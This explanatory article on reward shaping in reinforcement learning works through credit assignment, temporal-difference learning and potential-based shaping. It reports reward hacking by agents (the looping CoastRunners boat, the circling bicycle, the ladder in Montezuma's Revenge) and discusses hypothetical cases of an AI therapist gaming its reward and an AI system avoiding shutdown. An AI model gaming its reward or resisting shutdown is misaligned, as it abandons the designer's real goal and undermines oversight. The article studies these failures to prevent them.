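# Reward shaping and anxiety-like signals: how an agent can be made to pursue distant subgoals it does not value for their own sake

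## Why does a distant goal not move a learning agent step by step?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer adds rewards or penalties to the steps on the way to a goal so that the program can learn from them before it first reaches the goal. Some of these penalties continue until the program completes a step, much as anxiety about an unfinished task lasts until the task is finished. Hunger and fear are similar signals in animals, since they begin long before the animal starves or is bitten.

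A program that earns reward only at the end of a long task usually gets no sign that its early steps were right. Reward shaping addresses this problem. A small example shows why the problem arises and introduces the vocabulary.

### A key, a door and an exit

An agent, the program that makes the decisions, starts on square 3 of a row of seven squares numbered 1 to 7. A key lies on square 1, a locked door blocks square 5, and the exit is square 7. On each step the agent moves one square left or right. It picks up the key by landing on square 1 and can then walk through the door. Without the key, a move right from square 4 leaves it there. The shortest solution takes eight steps, two left and then six right, so the correct first move leads away from the exit.

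A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In this example, the state is the agent's square and whether it holds the key. The actions are "left" and "right". A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always move right" is a bad policy because it leaves the agent pushing at a locked door forever.

The reward is the number the agent receives at a step, which its training pushes it to accumulate. Suppose the step onto the exit earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones usually counted for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much less:

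G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the eight-step walk has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the agent wanders for 20 steps before starting the walk, the return falls to about 0.06. With γ = 1, both returns would be 1, so reaching the goal sooner would not increase the return.

The value of a state is the return expected from that state onwards. If the agent takes the shortest route, the values look like this:

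| State | Reward on arrival | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Square 3 without the key (start) | none | 0.48 |
| Square 1, key just picked up | 0 | 0.59 |
| Square 3 with the key | 0 | 0.73 |
| Square 5, door open | 0 | 0.90 |
| Square 7, exit | 1 | 0 |

The reward for a step can differ from the value of the state it leads to. Picking up the key earns no reward, but it puts the agent in a better position to earn reward later. Reaching the exit earns 1, but the exit state has no value because the episode ends there. Value also depends on the policy. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that picking up a key is worth nothing if the agent does not go on to open the door.

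An agent with the correct state values could solve the task by looking one step ahead. From the starting state, a move left leads to a state worth 0.53 and a move right to one worth 0.43, so the agent would move away from the exit to fetch the key. A distant goal can therefore move an agent step by step if the agent has these values, but it does not have them at the beginning of training.

### What random play costs

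A new agent has no basis for preferring one move to another, so it moves more or less at random. This works well enough on the seven squares because a wrong move sets the agent back only a step or two. Random moves reach the exit after 52 steps on average.

Now make it unforgiving. The agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. Write Eₙ for the average number of steps that random play needs to get n choices right in a row. To get there the agent must first get n − 1 right and then choose once more, and half the time that choice fails and it starts again from nothing. So

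Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ, which gives Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2.

Since E₁ = 2, the series runs 2, 6, 14, 30, and in general Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. With 20 choices, one success takes 2,097,150 steps. Each further choice roughly doubles that number, so 30 choices take over two billion. At ten steps a second, the 20-choice task would take about two and a half days and the 30-choice task nearly seven years.

Every reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal. An attempt that fails on the last choice earns the same reward as one that fails on the first, so the agent cannot learn that it came close. This is the problem of sparse reward, which comes rarely, typically only when the agent reaches the final goal.

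Sparse rewards guide learning very poorly, but designers still have good reason to start from them because they are easy to interpret. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a board game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The expected return is the probability of winning, so an agent that maximises it is doing what the designer wanted.

A distant goal is hard to learn from, even for an agent that reaches it regularly. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its size, or about 0.7%. The difference between a good action and a bad one is smaller still. If the agent steps the wrong way and has to step back, it arrives two steps later, and its expected return falls from 0.00657 to 0.00644 of the reward. An agent with exact values would still choose the better action, but a learning agent works from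 estimates, and their error easily hides a difference of about one part in ten thousand of the reward. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the distant reward back to 61% of its size, but the returns then include far more of the chance events along the way and are noisier to estimate.

### Credit assignment

Suppose the agent on the seven squares does get out, after 50-odd steps of wandering. Most of those steps did not matter. Working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for a later result is the problem of credit assignment, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised in 1961.

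Pignatelli and colleagues separate two conditions that they say the literature often confuses. When effects are delayed, actions may often change the outcome, but the change appears late. When rewards are sparse, most actions make no difference to the outcome, and only rare sequences of actions do. A long key-and-door task has both problems. Delay also causes errors in assigning credit, because most methods credit the actions closest to the reward. If the decisive action came early and nothing after it mattered much, those methods reinforce the wrong steps.

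The survey also separates exploration from credit assignment. Exploration has to produce the first success, largely by luck, and the agent then has to learn from it through credit assignment. A single success may not be enough, since several standard algorithms struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes and do much better when training replays them more often. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, how many successes a method needs before it starts to improve is a fundamental open question.

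The classic method for passing credit back is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it makes a small correction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected at s and what it expects after seeing one more step. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the agent closes in each update.

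In the key-and-door task, all estimates start at zero. Until the agent first reaches the exit, every error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no estimate changes. When it steps from square 6 onto the exit, it receives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the estimate for square 6 becomes 1, and every other estimate stays at zero. If the agent takes the shortest route again, the step from square 5 to square 6 produces an error of 0.9, so the estimate for square 5 becomes 0.9. Value moves back one step per run, reaching square 4 on the third run and the start on the eighth, when the estimate there becomes 0.48.

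That is the best case. With a more usual α of 0.1, the estimate at the start would be only about five billionths after eight perfect runs, and it would take many more runs to build up. Faster variants update many earlier states at once or replay old experience, so value spreads back from the goal sooner. But they have nothing to pass back until the agent has succeeded once.

### Why an agent may go for the key

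An agent may head for the key for one of three different reasons. Its behaviour looks the same in each case until circumstances change, for example when someone bricks up the door.

The agent may be planning, using a model of the task to predict what each action leads to. It works out that the key opens the door and the door leads to the exit. As soon as its model includes the bricks, it drops the key from its plans.

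Or the agent may have learned that holding the key has value. It then needs no model and no reasoning about doors, only a stored number that experience has raised. If the door is bricked up, such an agent keeps fetching the key until the lack of reward has lowered that number through the same step-by-step corrections that raised it.

Or the key itself may pay. If the designer gives the agent 0.5 for picking up the key, fetching it is worthwhile whether or not the door opens, and remains so for as long as the payment continues. (Whether training of this kind makes the agent value the key for its own sake is a separate question.)

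Shaping and anxiety-like signals both work by rewarding or penalising the agent directly. A shaping reward is an extra reward or penalty on an intermediate step, added to speed up learning. Knox similarly defines reward shaping as reward added to the true reward to aid learning, for example as a hint about how to behave. He finds it in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, where the hints include rewards for staying close to the centre of the lane.

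In the example of 20 choices in a row, adding a reward after the tenth cuts the average search from two million steps to a little over 14,000, if we generously assume that the agent knows the first half perfectly once it has reached that reward. Random play reaches the reward in 2,046 steps on average. The agent then needs an average of 1,024 attempts to get through the second half by chance. Those attempts take about 12,300 steps, most of them spent repeating the first half. The added reward also gives temporal-difference learning an earlier place to start, since value spreads backwards from the tenth choice exactly as it would from the goal.

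The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping at a wooden ball with its beak. After waiting a long time for a swipe to reward, they began rewarding anything that faintly resembled one, such as a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the bird was knocking the ball around the box. Skinner stopped rewarding the crude early versions as the pigeon improved, whereas a shaping reward in a computer program often stays in place throughout training.

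An anxiety-like signal is a negative signal that an agent receives now because it predicts a failure or because a step remains undone. The signal ends when the agent removes the threat or completes the step. The term describes what the signal does and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

For the undone step, the agent loses 0.1 on every step that ends with the key still on the floor. If it walks straight to the key, it loses 0.1 once. If it never picks the key up, the discounted losses add up to 1 with γ = 0.9, equal to the reward for reaching the exit. For the predicted failure, the exit locks after a fixed time, and a penalty applies whenever the agent is running late and stops when it has caught up. This anxiety-like signal is itself a negative reward, so it counts towards the return even if the agent gets out in time. A low value for being late would also steer the agent, but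 a value is only a forecast of future rewards.

When a designer adds any shaping reward, the agent maximises a different sum of rewards from the one that expressed the goal. The best policy for the new sum may be to circle a rewarded square forever.

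## What goes wrong when an intermediate step is simply given a reward?

Adding more intermediate rewards speeds up learning further. In the task of 20 correct choices in a row, adding rewards after the fifth and fifteenth choices to the one after the tenth cuts the average search from about 14,000 steps to about 1,200. A reward after every choice cuts it to 420. These figures rest on the same generous assumption about what the agent has already learned.

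But even one such reward can keep the agent from pursuing the goal. Suppose the designer rewards only the tenth choice, with 0.5. The goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and a wrong choice still sends the agent back to the start. With γ = 0.99, making all 20 choices correctly gives a return of about 1.28. Repeatedly making ten correct choices and then a wrong one gives a return of about 4.36, because the agent collects 0.5 every eleven steps forever. Any reward above about 0.11 for the tenth choice makes this loop the best policy, so more training will not fix the problem.

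### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. Their agent had to learn to balance and to ride to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Some later retellings say it circled the goal. The agent earned reward during the half or so of each lap that took it closer to the goal and lost none during the rest.

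Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a line, with the goal after the last. The final step onto the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. He then adds 3 to the reward for each forward step before the final one. Those steps now give 2, while a step back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it rolls forward and back. Without discounting, making another such round trip before going to the goal always increases the total reward.

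Discounting can prevent this problem, because it makes delayed rewards worth less. With γ = 0.99, the agent in Klassen's example still does best by going straight to the goal, but with γ above about 0.995 it does better by rolling back and forth. However, a designer whose goal is hundreds of steps away has good reason to choose a γ that high.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of this failure, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none for their progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they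 reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players and more than any boat could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That fairly describes their effect, but OpenAI's researchers had not added them to speed up learning. The points came with the game, whose designers presumably expected players to want to finish the race anyway.

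An intermediate reward can also work against the task without creating a loop. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes a reward for staying close to a path, combined with a penalty for leaning. The penalty helps the agent learn to stay upright, but a bicycle has to lean to follow a curve.

In their 1998 textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers not to reward subgoals. They argue that the reward should express what the designer wants, not how to get it. An agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal.

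In chess, following this advice means basing the reward only on how the game ends, as Van Roy does in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025). A player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win, so protecting her needs no separate reward.

The advice removes the loops but brings back the two-million-step search. Designers can instead use a form of shaping reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

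### Praise for a step in the right direction

People who teach by reward tend to reward subgoals without noticing the loops this creates. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Each participant watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

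Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a reward-maximising dog could exploit by walking in a loop. One loop led up the path and back to the start through the garden. If a shock counts as −1 and treats as 1, a dog would have gained an average of 1.20 per lap. The punishments for entering the garden were too small to cancel the rewards for walking along the path and for leaving the garden.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. A participant who praised a step was telling the dog that it was correct, and expected the dog to work out the rest. About 15 participants fitted this description closely. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing back and forth.

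The participants in this experiment never saw a dog exploit their feedback, and seeing it might have made them more careful. But Ho and colleagues also report a strong bias towards communication in later experiments, where participants trained agents that learned as they went. A program that treats such feedback as reward to accumulate will misinterpret it.

### The agent on the ladder

Designers can also have a program learn the reward from human judgements. In 2018 Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way on Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

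Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this case to explain a general error, which they call conflating reward and value. In a video that shows the learned reward alongside the game, the reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder. Reaching the top rung has value because it brings the agent closer to the key, but the game gives no points for it. The program that learned the reward had apparently treated this value as reward.

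They report similar behaviour in another game, Private Eye, where the agent moved left and right below a window with a suspect behind it. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. They think the agent may also have received learned reward for near misses, which would be a separate fault.

Marklund and colleagues built a very small example to show that conflation can do serious harm. An agent that earns reward for being in states that people value can end up doing the task very differently from how a person would.

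### A small error with a large effect

The three states in the example are a common state, a subgoal and a final goal. Each step earns 0 in the common state, −1 at the subgoal and a large reward M at the goal. The agent can choose to stay or move. Each attempt to move from the common state to the subgoal succeeds with only a small probability ε. Moving from the subgoal to the goal always works, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state.

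The designer wants to maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the subgoal and one at the goal. It earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, and no policy does better. Staying in the common state earns 0 a step. The worst policy, going to the subgoal and staying there, earns −1 a step.

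Suppose training uses a proxy reward that gives 1 at the subgoal instead of −1 and otherwise matches the true reward. Under this proxy, an agent that keeps making trips to the goal earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while an agent that stays at the subgoal earns 1 a step. Training therefore favours staying at the subgoal, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

Even a subgoal reward below 1 can make staying at the subgoal the better choice. Over 102 steps, an agent that stays collects the subgoal's reward 102 times, while an agent that makes the trip to the goal collects it once and the goal's reward of 20 once. Staying yields more total reward if the subgoal's reward exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198, which is under 1% of the goal's reward.

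To make "slightly wrong" precise, Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy and V* for the value of each state under the best policy. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree β, a number above 0 and at most 1, if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c and some number k. These two numbers only rescale and shift the proxy, which does not affect the choice between policies. With β = 1 the proxy consists entirely of value, and a small β mixes only a little value into the true reward.

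Because there is no discounting here, V* needs a slightly different definition from before. It measures how much extra reward the agent collects over time by starting in one state and not another, if it follows the best policy from then on. Taking the common state as zero, the example gives these numbers:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
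| Subgoal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Final goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The proxy in the last column is nine parts reward to one part value. Its figure for the goal is almost exactly right and is still about twenty times its figure for the subgoal. Yet an agent that maximises this proxy will stay at the subgoal, where it earns 0.96 a step, because trips to the goal average only about 0.21 a step.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best under the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step.

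The theorem holds because the subgoal is only one step from the goal, so its value is almost as large as M. Mixing in a share β of value adds about βM to the subgoal's reward, which the agent can collect on every step by staying there. The goal gives a reward of M, but the agent can reach it only about once every 1/ε steps, so going there earns an average of about εM per step. Staying at the subgoal therefore earns more roughly when βM − 1 > εM, or β > ε + 1/M. In the example, this approximation gives a threshold of 0.06, compared with the exact value of 0.061.

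The proof in the 2025 version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses much more cautious bounds, requiring ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.1, the goal would have to be worth more than 900, although the table shows that 20 is enough when ε is 0.01.

### Two warning signs

Marklund and colleagues draw from the example two conditions that put a task at risk. The first is that some states earn a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often. The second is that there are high-value states the agent can visit often, but which earn a reward well below average.

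The chance of leaving the common state, ε, controls how often the agent can visit the goal. If ε were 1, moving would always work and a round trip would take three steps. Under the proxy that gives a reward of 1 at the subgoal, trips to the goal would average 7 per step, while staying at the subgoal would earn 1. The agent would go to the goal every time, and the error in the proxy would do no harm.

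The agent stays at the subgoal only if it can also collect the proxy reward there repeatedly. If it could collect that reward only once per trip, it would gain nothing by staying and would move on. How much the agent loses by staying depends on the subgoal's true reward. If that were 0.1 per step, the agent would still get about half of the best possible average reward.

The arcade games have a similar structure. According to Marklund and colleagues, completing the level in Montezuma's Revenge ended the game, so the agent could never collect that reward twice, but it could stand on the ladder indefinitely. In the boat race, an agent can finish only once per race, while the targets keep reappearing.

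### How human choices turn value into reward

Conflation can occur even when nobody decides to reward a subgoal. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream. The assistant cannot tell which is true from her choice alone.

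A standard method of learning rewards, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, has the same difficulty. A person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program then searches for rewards that explain many such choices, on the assumption that people compare the total reward earned in each clip.

Van Roy illustrates the flaw with a robot that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a treasure in the corner of a grid and nothing anywhere else. If a person compares two clips and the robot reaches the treasure in neither, both contain zero reward, so the method assumes that the person has no preference. But most people would pick the clip in which the robot gets closer. The method can fit that choice only by assigning some reward to the squares near the treasure.

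Theorem 2 describes the extreme case. It assumes that people judge a clip by adding the value of its final state to the rewards earned before that state. It also assumes that each comparison shows two one-step clips starting from the same state, and that the comparisons together connect all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward for each state then equals that state's value plus a constant.

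In the proof, both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out. The person's choice then depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The program assumes the choice depends on a difference in reward, so it gives the final states rewards that differ by the same amount.

In the three-state example, the program would learn a reward of 18.63 for the subgoal and 19.81 for the goal. These differ by about 1.2, while the true rewards differ by 21. An agent that stays at the subgoal earns 18.63 per step under the learned reward, compared with about 0.38 for one that repeatedly travels to the goal.

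Theorem 3 shows that the agent ends up with a true reward of −1 per step whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. The goal is worth visiting only if M is greater than 1, so the method fails in almost every version of the example where the agent has a reason to go there.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption. With these numbers, the model of human choice implies that a person would choose staying in the common state over reaching the subgoal only about once in 120 million comparisons. No real dataset could give a precise estimate of a gap of 18.63 from choices that lopsided. But with a smaller dataset, the program would still rate the subgoal well above the common state, and a reward of only about 0.2 is enough to keep the agent at the subgoal. Marklund and colleagues expect that with longer clips the program would learn a mixture of reward and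 value, which in this example still causes the failure.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a remedy in 2024. Van Roy explains that the program assumes from the start that people judge clips partly by where they end, and it learns a reward and a value for each state separately. This addresses the cause directly, but Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even a little conflation of the two causes trouble.

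A lot depends on what people's judgements express. Knox and colleagues (2024), whose work Marklund and colleagues discuss, considered judgements of how good an action is compared with the best one available. The best action scores 0 and any other scores less. In the three-state example, staying at the subgoal would score −1.19 and moving on would score 0, so an agent that used these scores as rewards would go to the goal. Knox and colleagues confirmed that exact scores preserve the best policies, but found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the scores were approximate.

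### A therapist and a shutdown

Marklund and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of how the error might matter outside games. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' choices between transcripts would probably give credit for the early successes, since they are signs of progress. Once a patient is cured and stops coming, the program gets no more reward from treating them. It could therefore get the most reward by having patients repeatedly resist for a minute, never moving on to the longer periods that would cure them.

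Marklund and colleagues accept that a company that noticed this would surely fix it, but they point out that the program might then pursue another subgoal that needs its own fix.

In the other example, the designer's final goal is for an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have value, and the system receives a conflated reward for taking them. It could then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. The usual argument is that a system will avoid shutdown because it cannot achieve its goals when it is off, but here it would avoid shutdown because of a reward that the designer meant to encourage shutdown.

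In both examples, the problem arises only because the agent can repeat the rewarded step. If a therapy program received credit for a one-minute success only once per patient, it would earn nothing more by repeating that step instead of moving on.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem, and the question of how the failure shows up in real environments, to future work. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for practice, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value. They still expect anticipated future reward to strongly influence learned rewards.

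The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward, but many agents discount later rewards. Discounting weakens the result because it reduces the weight of the long wait that follows a visit to the goal. With M = 20, ε = 0.01 and a proxy reward of 1 at the subgoal, an agent with γ = 0.9 leaves the subgoal and collects the reward of 20. With γ of about 0.96 or higher, including the common setting of 0.99, it stays at the subgoal.

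## When can intermediate rewards be added without changing the best policy?

A rewarded subgoal creates a loop when the agent can collect the reward, go back and collect it again. Ng, Harada and Russell took the profit out of such loops by charging the agent for going back. In their method, the designer gives each state s a score, written Φ(s), which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The rule that assigns the scores is the potential function. On each step from s to the next state s′, the agent receives the task's own reward plus a shaping reward

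F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding the shaping reward F leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer chooses. This property is called policy invariance. They also proved that no other kind of shaping reward has this property in every environment.

### A bonus for entering the key room

For example, an agent moves one room per step along a row of four rooms: a start room, a key room, a hall and an exit. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and reaching the exit earns a reward of 5 and ends the episode.

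Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every entry to the key room. An agent that walks straight out earns 1 on its first step and 5 on its third, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. An agent that shuttles between the start and the key room earns 1 on every other step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, so the best policy is now to stay in the building forever.

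With a potential of 1 in the key room and 0 everywhere else, entering the key room gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving it gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes a step later. Going back and forth is therefore worth 0. Walking straight out is worth 0.9 − 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.05, the same as before the designer added anything.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The same cancellation happens on every path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

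[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving at s₁ and loses the same amount on leaving it. Every later state cancels in the same way, so after T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the term with γᵀ goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

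Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterwards. After shaping, the corresponding figure is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action available in state s loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions, and therefore the best action, does not change. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but going round the whole loop cannot raise the agent's total.

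### Why other forms are not always safe

By the other half of the theorem, a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards can guarantee that shaping keeps the best policy the same only by using a potential (apart from rescaling all the rewards). If the shaping reward comes from a potential, any two routes that start in the same state and reach the same end state two steps later earn the same shaping total. If it does not, at least one such pair of routes earns different totals. Someone could then build a task in which the true reward slightly favours the route with the lower shaping total, and the shaping would reverse the choice.

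The bonus for the key room fails in this way. A round trip from the hall to the key room earns 1, while one to an empty cupboard earns 0. If the cupboard held a true reward of 0.5, the bonus would send the agent to the wrong room.

Many rewards that do not come from a potential still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

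The anxiety-like penalty of 0.1 per step on the seven squares is harmless because the shortest route remains the best. But this penalty does not come from a potential. With γ = 0.9, the designer could get the same penalty for each idle step from a potential by setting Φ to 1 while the key is on the floor and to 0 once the agent holds it, but picking up the key would then bring a penalty of 1. The discounted penalties would total 1 however long the agent waited, so hurrying would not reduce them.

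A penalty that lasts until the step is done therefore changes what the agent is maximising. The designer may want this change, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is safe.

### The ideal potential

Ng, Harada and Russell singled out one potential as especially good, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) recall in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. It is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. In the four rooms, V* is 4.05 at the start, 4.5 in the key room, 5 in the hall and 0 at the exit. With these numbers as the potential, the rewards become:

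| Step | Task reward | Task reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Start to key room | 0 | 0 |
| Key room to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to exit | 5 | 0 |
| Key room back to start | 0 | −0.86 |
| Hall back to key room | 0 | −0.95 |

The agent receives zero reward for every correct step and an immediate penalty for every wrong one. Where chance affects the outcome, the best action's reward is zero on average. The agent no longer has to reach the exit to learn whether its first step was right.

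In the task of 20 correct choices in a row, this potential would shorten the search from two million steps to about 125, assuming the agent never repeats a choice that has brought a penalty. The agent gets each choice wrong at first with probability one half, and a mistake at choice k wastes k steps. The wasted steps therefore average half of 1 + 2 + … + 20, or 105, and the successful run takes another 20.

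A designer who knew V* would already have the solution, so in practice designers use approximations of V*. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a well-chosen potential lets the agent be much more short-sighted. One project trained directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, so the agent considered only the next reward. In its main test, balancing a pole on a cart, the project used a value function obtained in simulation as the potential. When that function was too inaccurate, the project had to raise the discount factor.

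### Approximate values

An inaccurate potential still leaves the best policy unchanged, because any error in Φ cancels along with the rest of Φ. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) also explains this by showing that an agent that receives potential-based shaping learns in the same way as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ as its estimate of value.

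The temporal-difference error shows why. With shaping it is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

which rearranges to

r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)].

This is the ordinary error for an agent whose estimates are V + Φ. A shaped agent that starts with estimates of zero therefore makes the same corrections as an unshaped agent that starts with estimates of Φ. Wiewiora proved this for estimates of Q. The two agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, as when an agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks or for every learning rule.

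A potential can therefore guide the agent with an estimate of each state's value without letting it accumulate reward from that estimate. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent could gain reward by standing there. If the same number had served as a potential, climbing up would have earned a reward, climbing down would have brought a penalty of about the same size, and standing at the top would have brought a small penalty on every step. But this only works when the task's own reward is available separately, and the program in that experiment had to learn the whole reward from human judgements.

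The same reasoning helps explain why the scores that Knox and colleagues (2024) studied are safe as rewards when they are exact. The exact score of an action is its advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q* is the expected return under the best policy. The advantage equals the average shaped reward when Φ = V*. Approximate scores are not guaranteed to be safe, because their errors may not cancel.

Suppose an agent is 500 steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. The exact score for a step away from the goal is about −0.00013. If the scores for stepping away and stepping back are each 0.001 too high, pacing back and forth is worth about 0.09, while walking to the goal is worth 0 under exact scores. The agent will therefore pace unless similar errors favour the route to the goal. An error of 0.001 in a potential could not have this effect.

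### Where the episode ends

If the episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the sum, and the agent may be able to influence it by choosing where to finish. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that this can change what the agent learns. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the episode.

Suppose the hall also has a trapdoor that ends the episode and earns no reward of its own, but the designer has given it a potential of 6. The exit has a potential of 0 and earns 5. If the hall's potential is 0, jumping through the trapdoor earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent chooses the trapdoor over the exit.

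If the episode had continued, later losses would have cancelled this gain. The agent loses 0.6 per step while it remains in a state with a potential of 6, and those losses add up to 6 when discounted to the moment of arrival. The trapdoor increases the agent's total reward only because the episode ends before these losses begin. When a program learns the potential, the designer has to explicitly force it to be zero in terminal states.

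### Subgoals that come in order

A potential based only on the agent's position cannot represent progress through a sequence of subgoals. If a robot has to visit stations A, B and C in that order, standing at B is progress only if it has already been to A. The designer therefore has to make the state include which stations the robot has already visited.

A common way to do this is a reward machine, a short list of stages with a rule for moving from each stage to the next. The potential can then rise with each stage. Bahrpeyma points out that the scores the potential assigns are fixed and only the stage changes, though the potential may appear to change during the task. The original theorem therefore applies to the larger state that combines position and stage.

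Remembering past visits also lets a designer give a bonus only once. This prevents loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions that such a bonus can still change which path the agent prefers. Suppose the agent is in the hall and does not need the key to get out. Leaving at once earns 5. With a one-time bonus of 1 for visiting the key room, going there first is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so the agent makes a pointless detour. A potential that rises to 1 after the visit and drops to 0 at the exit avoids this, because the detour is then worth 4.05, the same as without shaping.

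### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to improve a potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that this is safe if each step uses the scores in force at the time:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The agent gains a state's current score, or potential, when it arrives and loses that same amount when it leaves, so the gains and losses still cancel. The potentials must be bounded, and terminal states still need a potential of zero.

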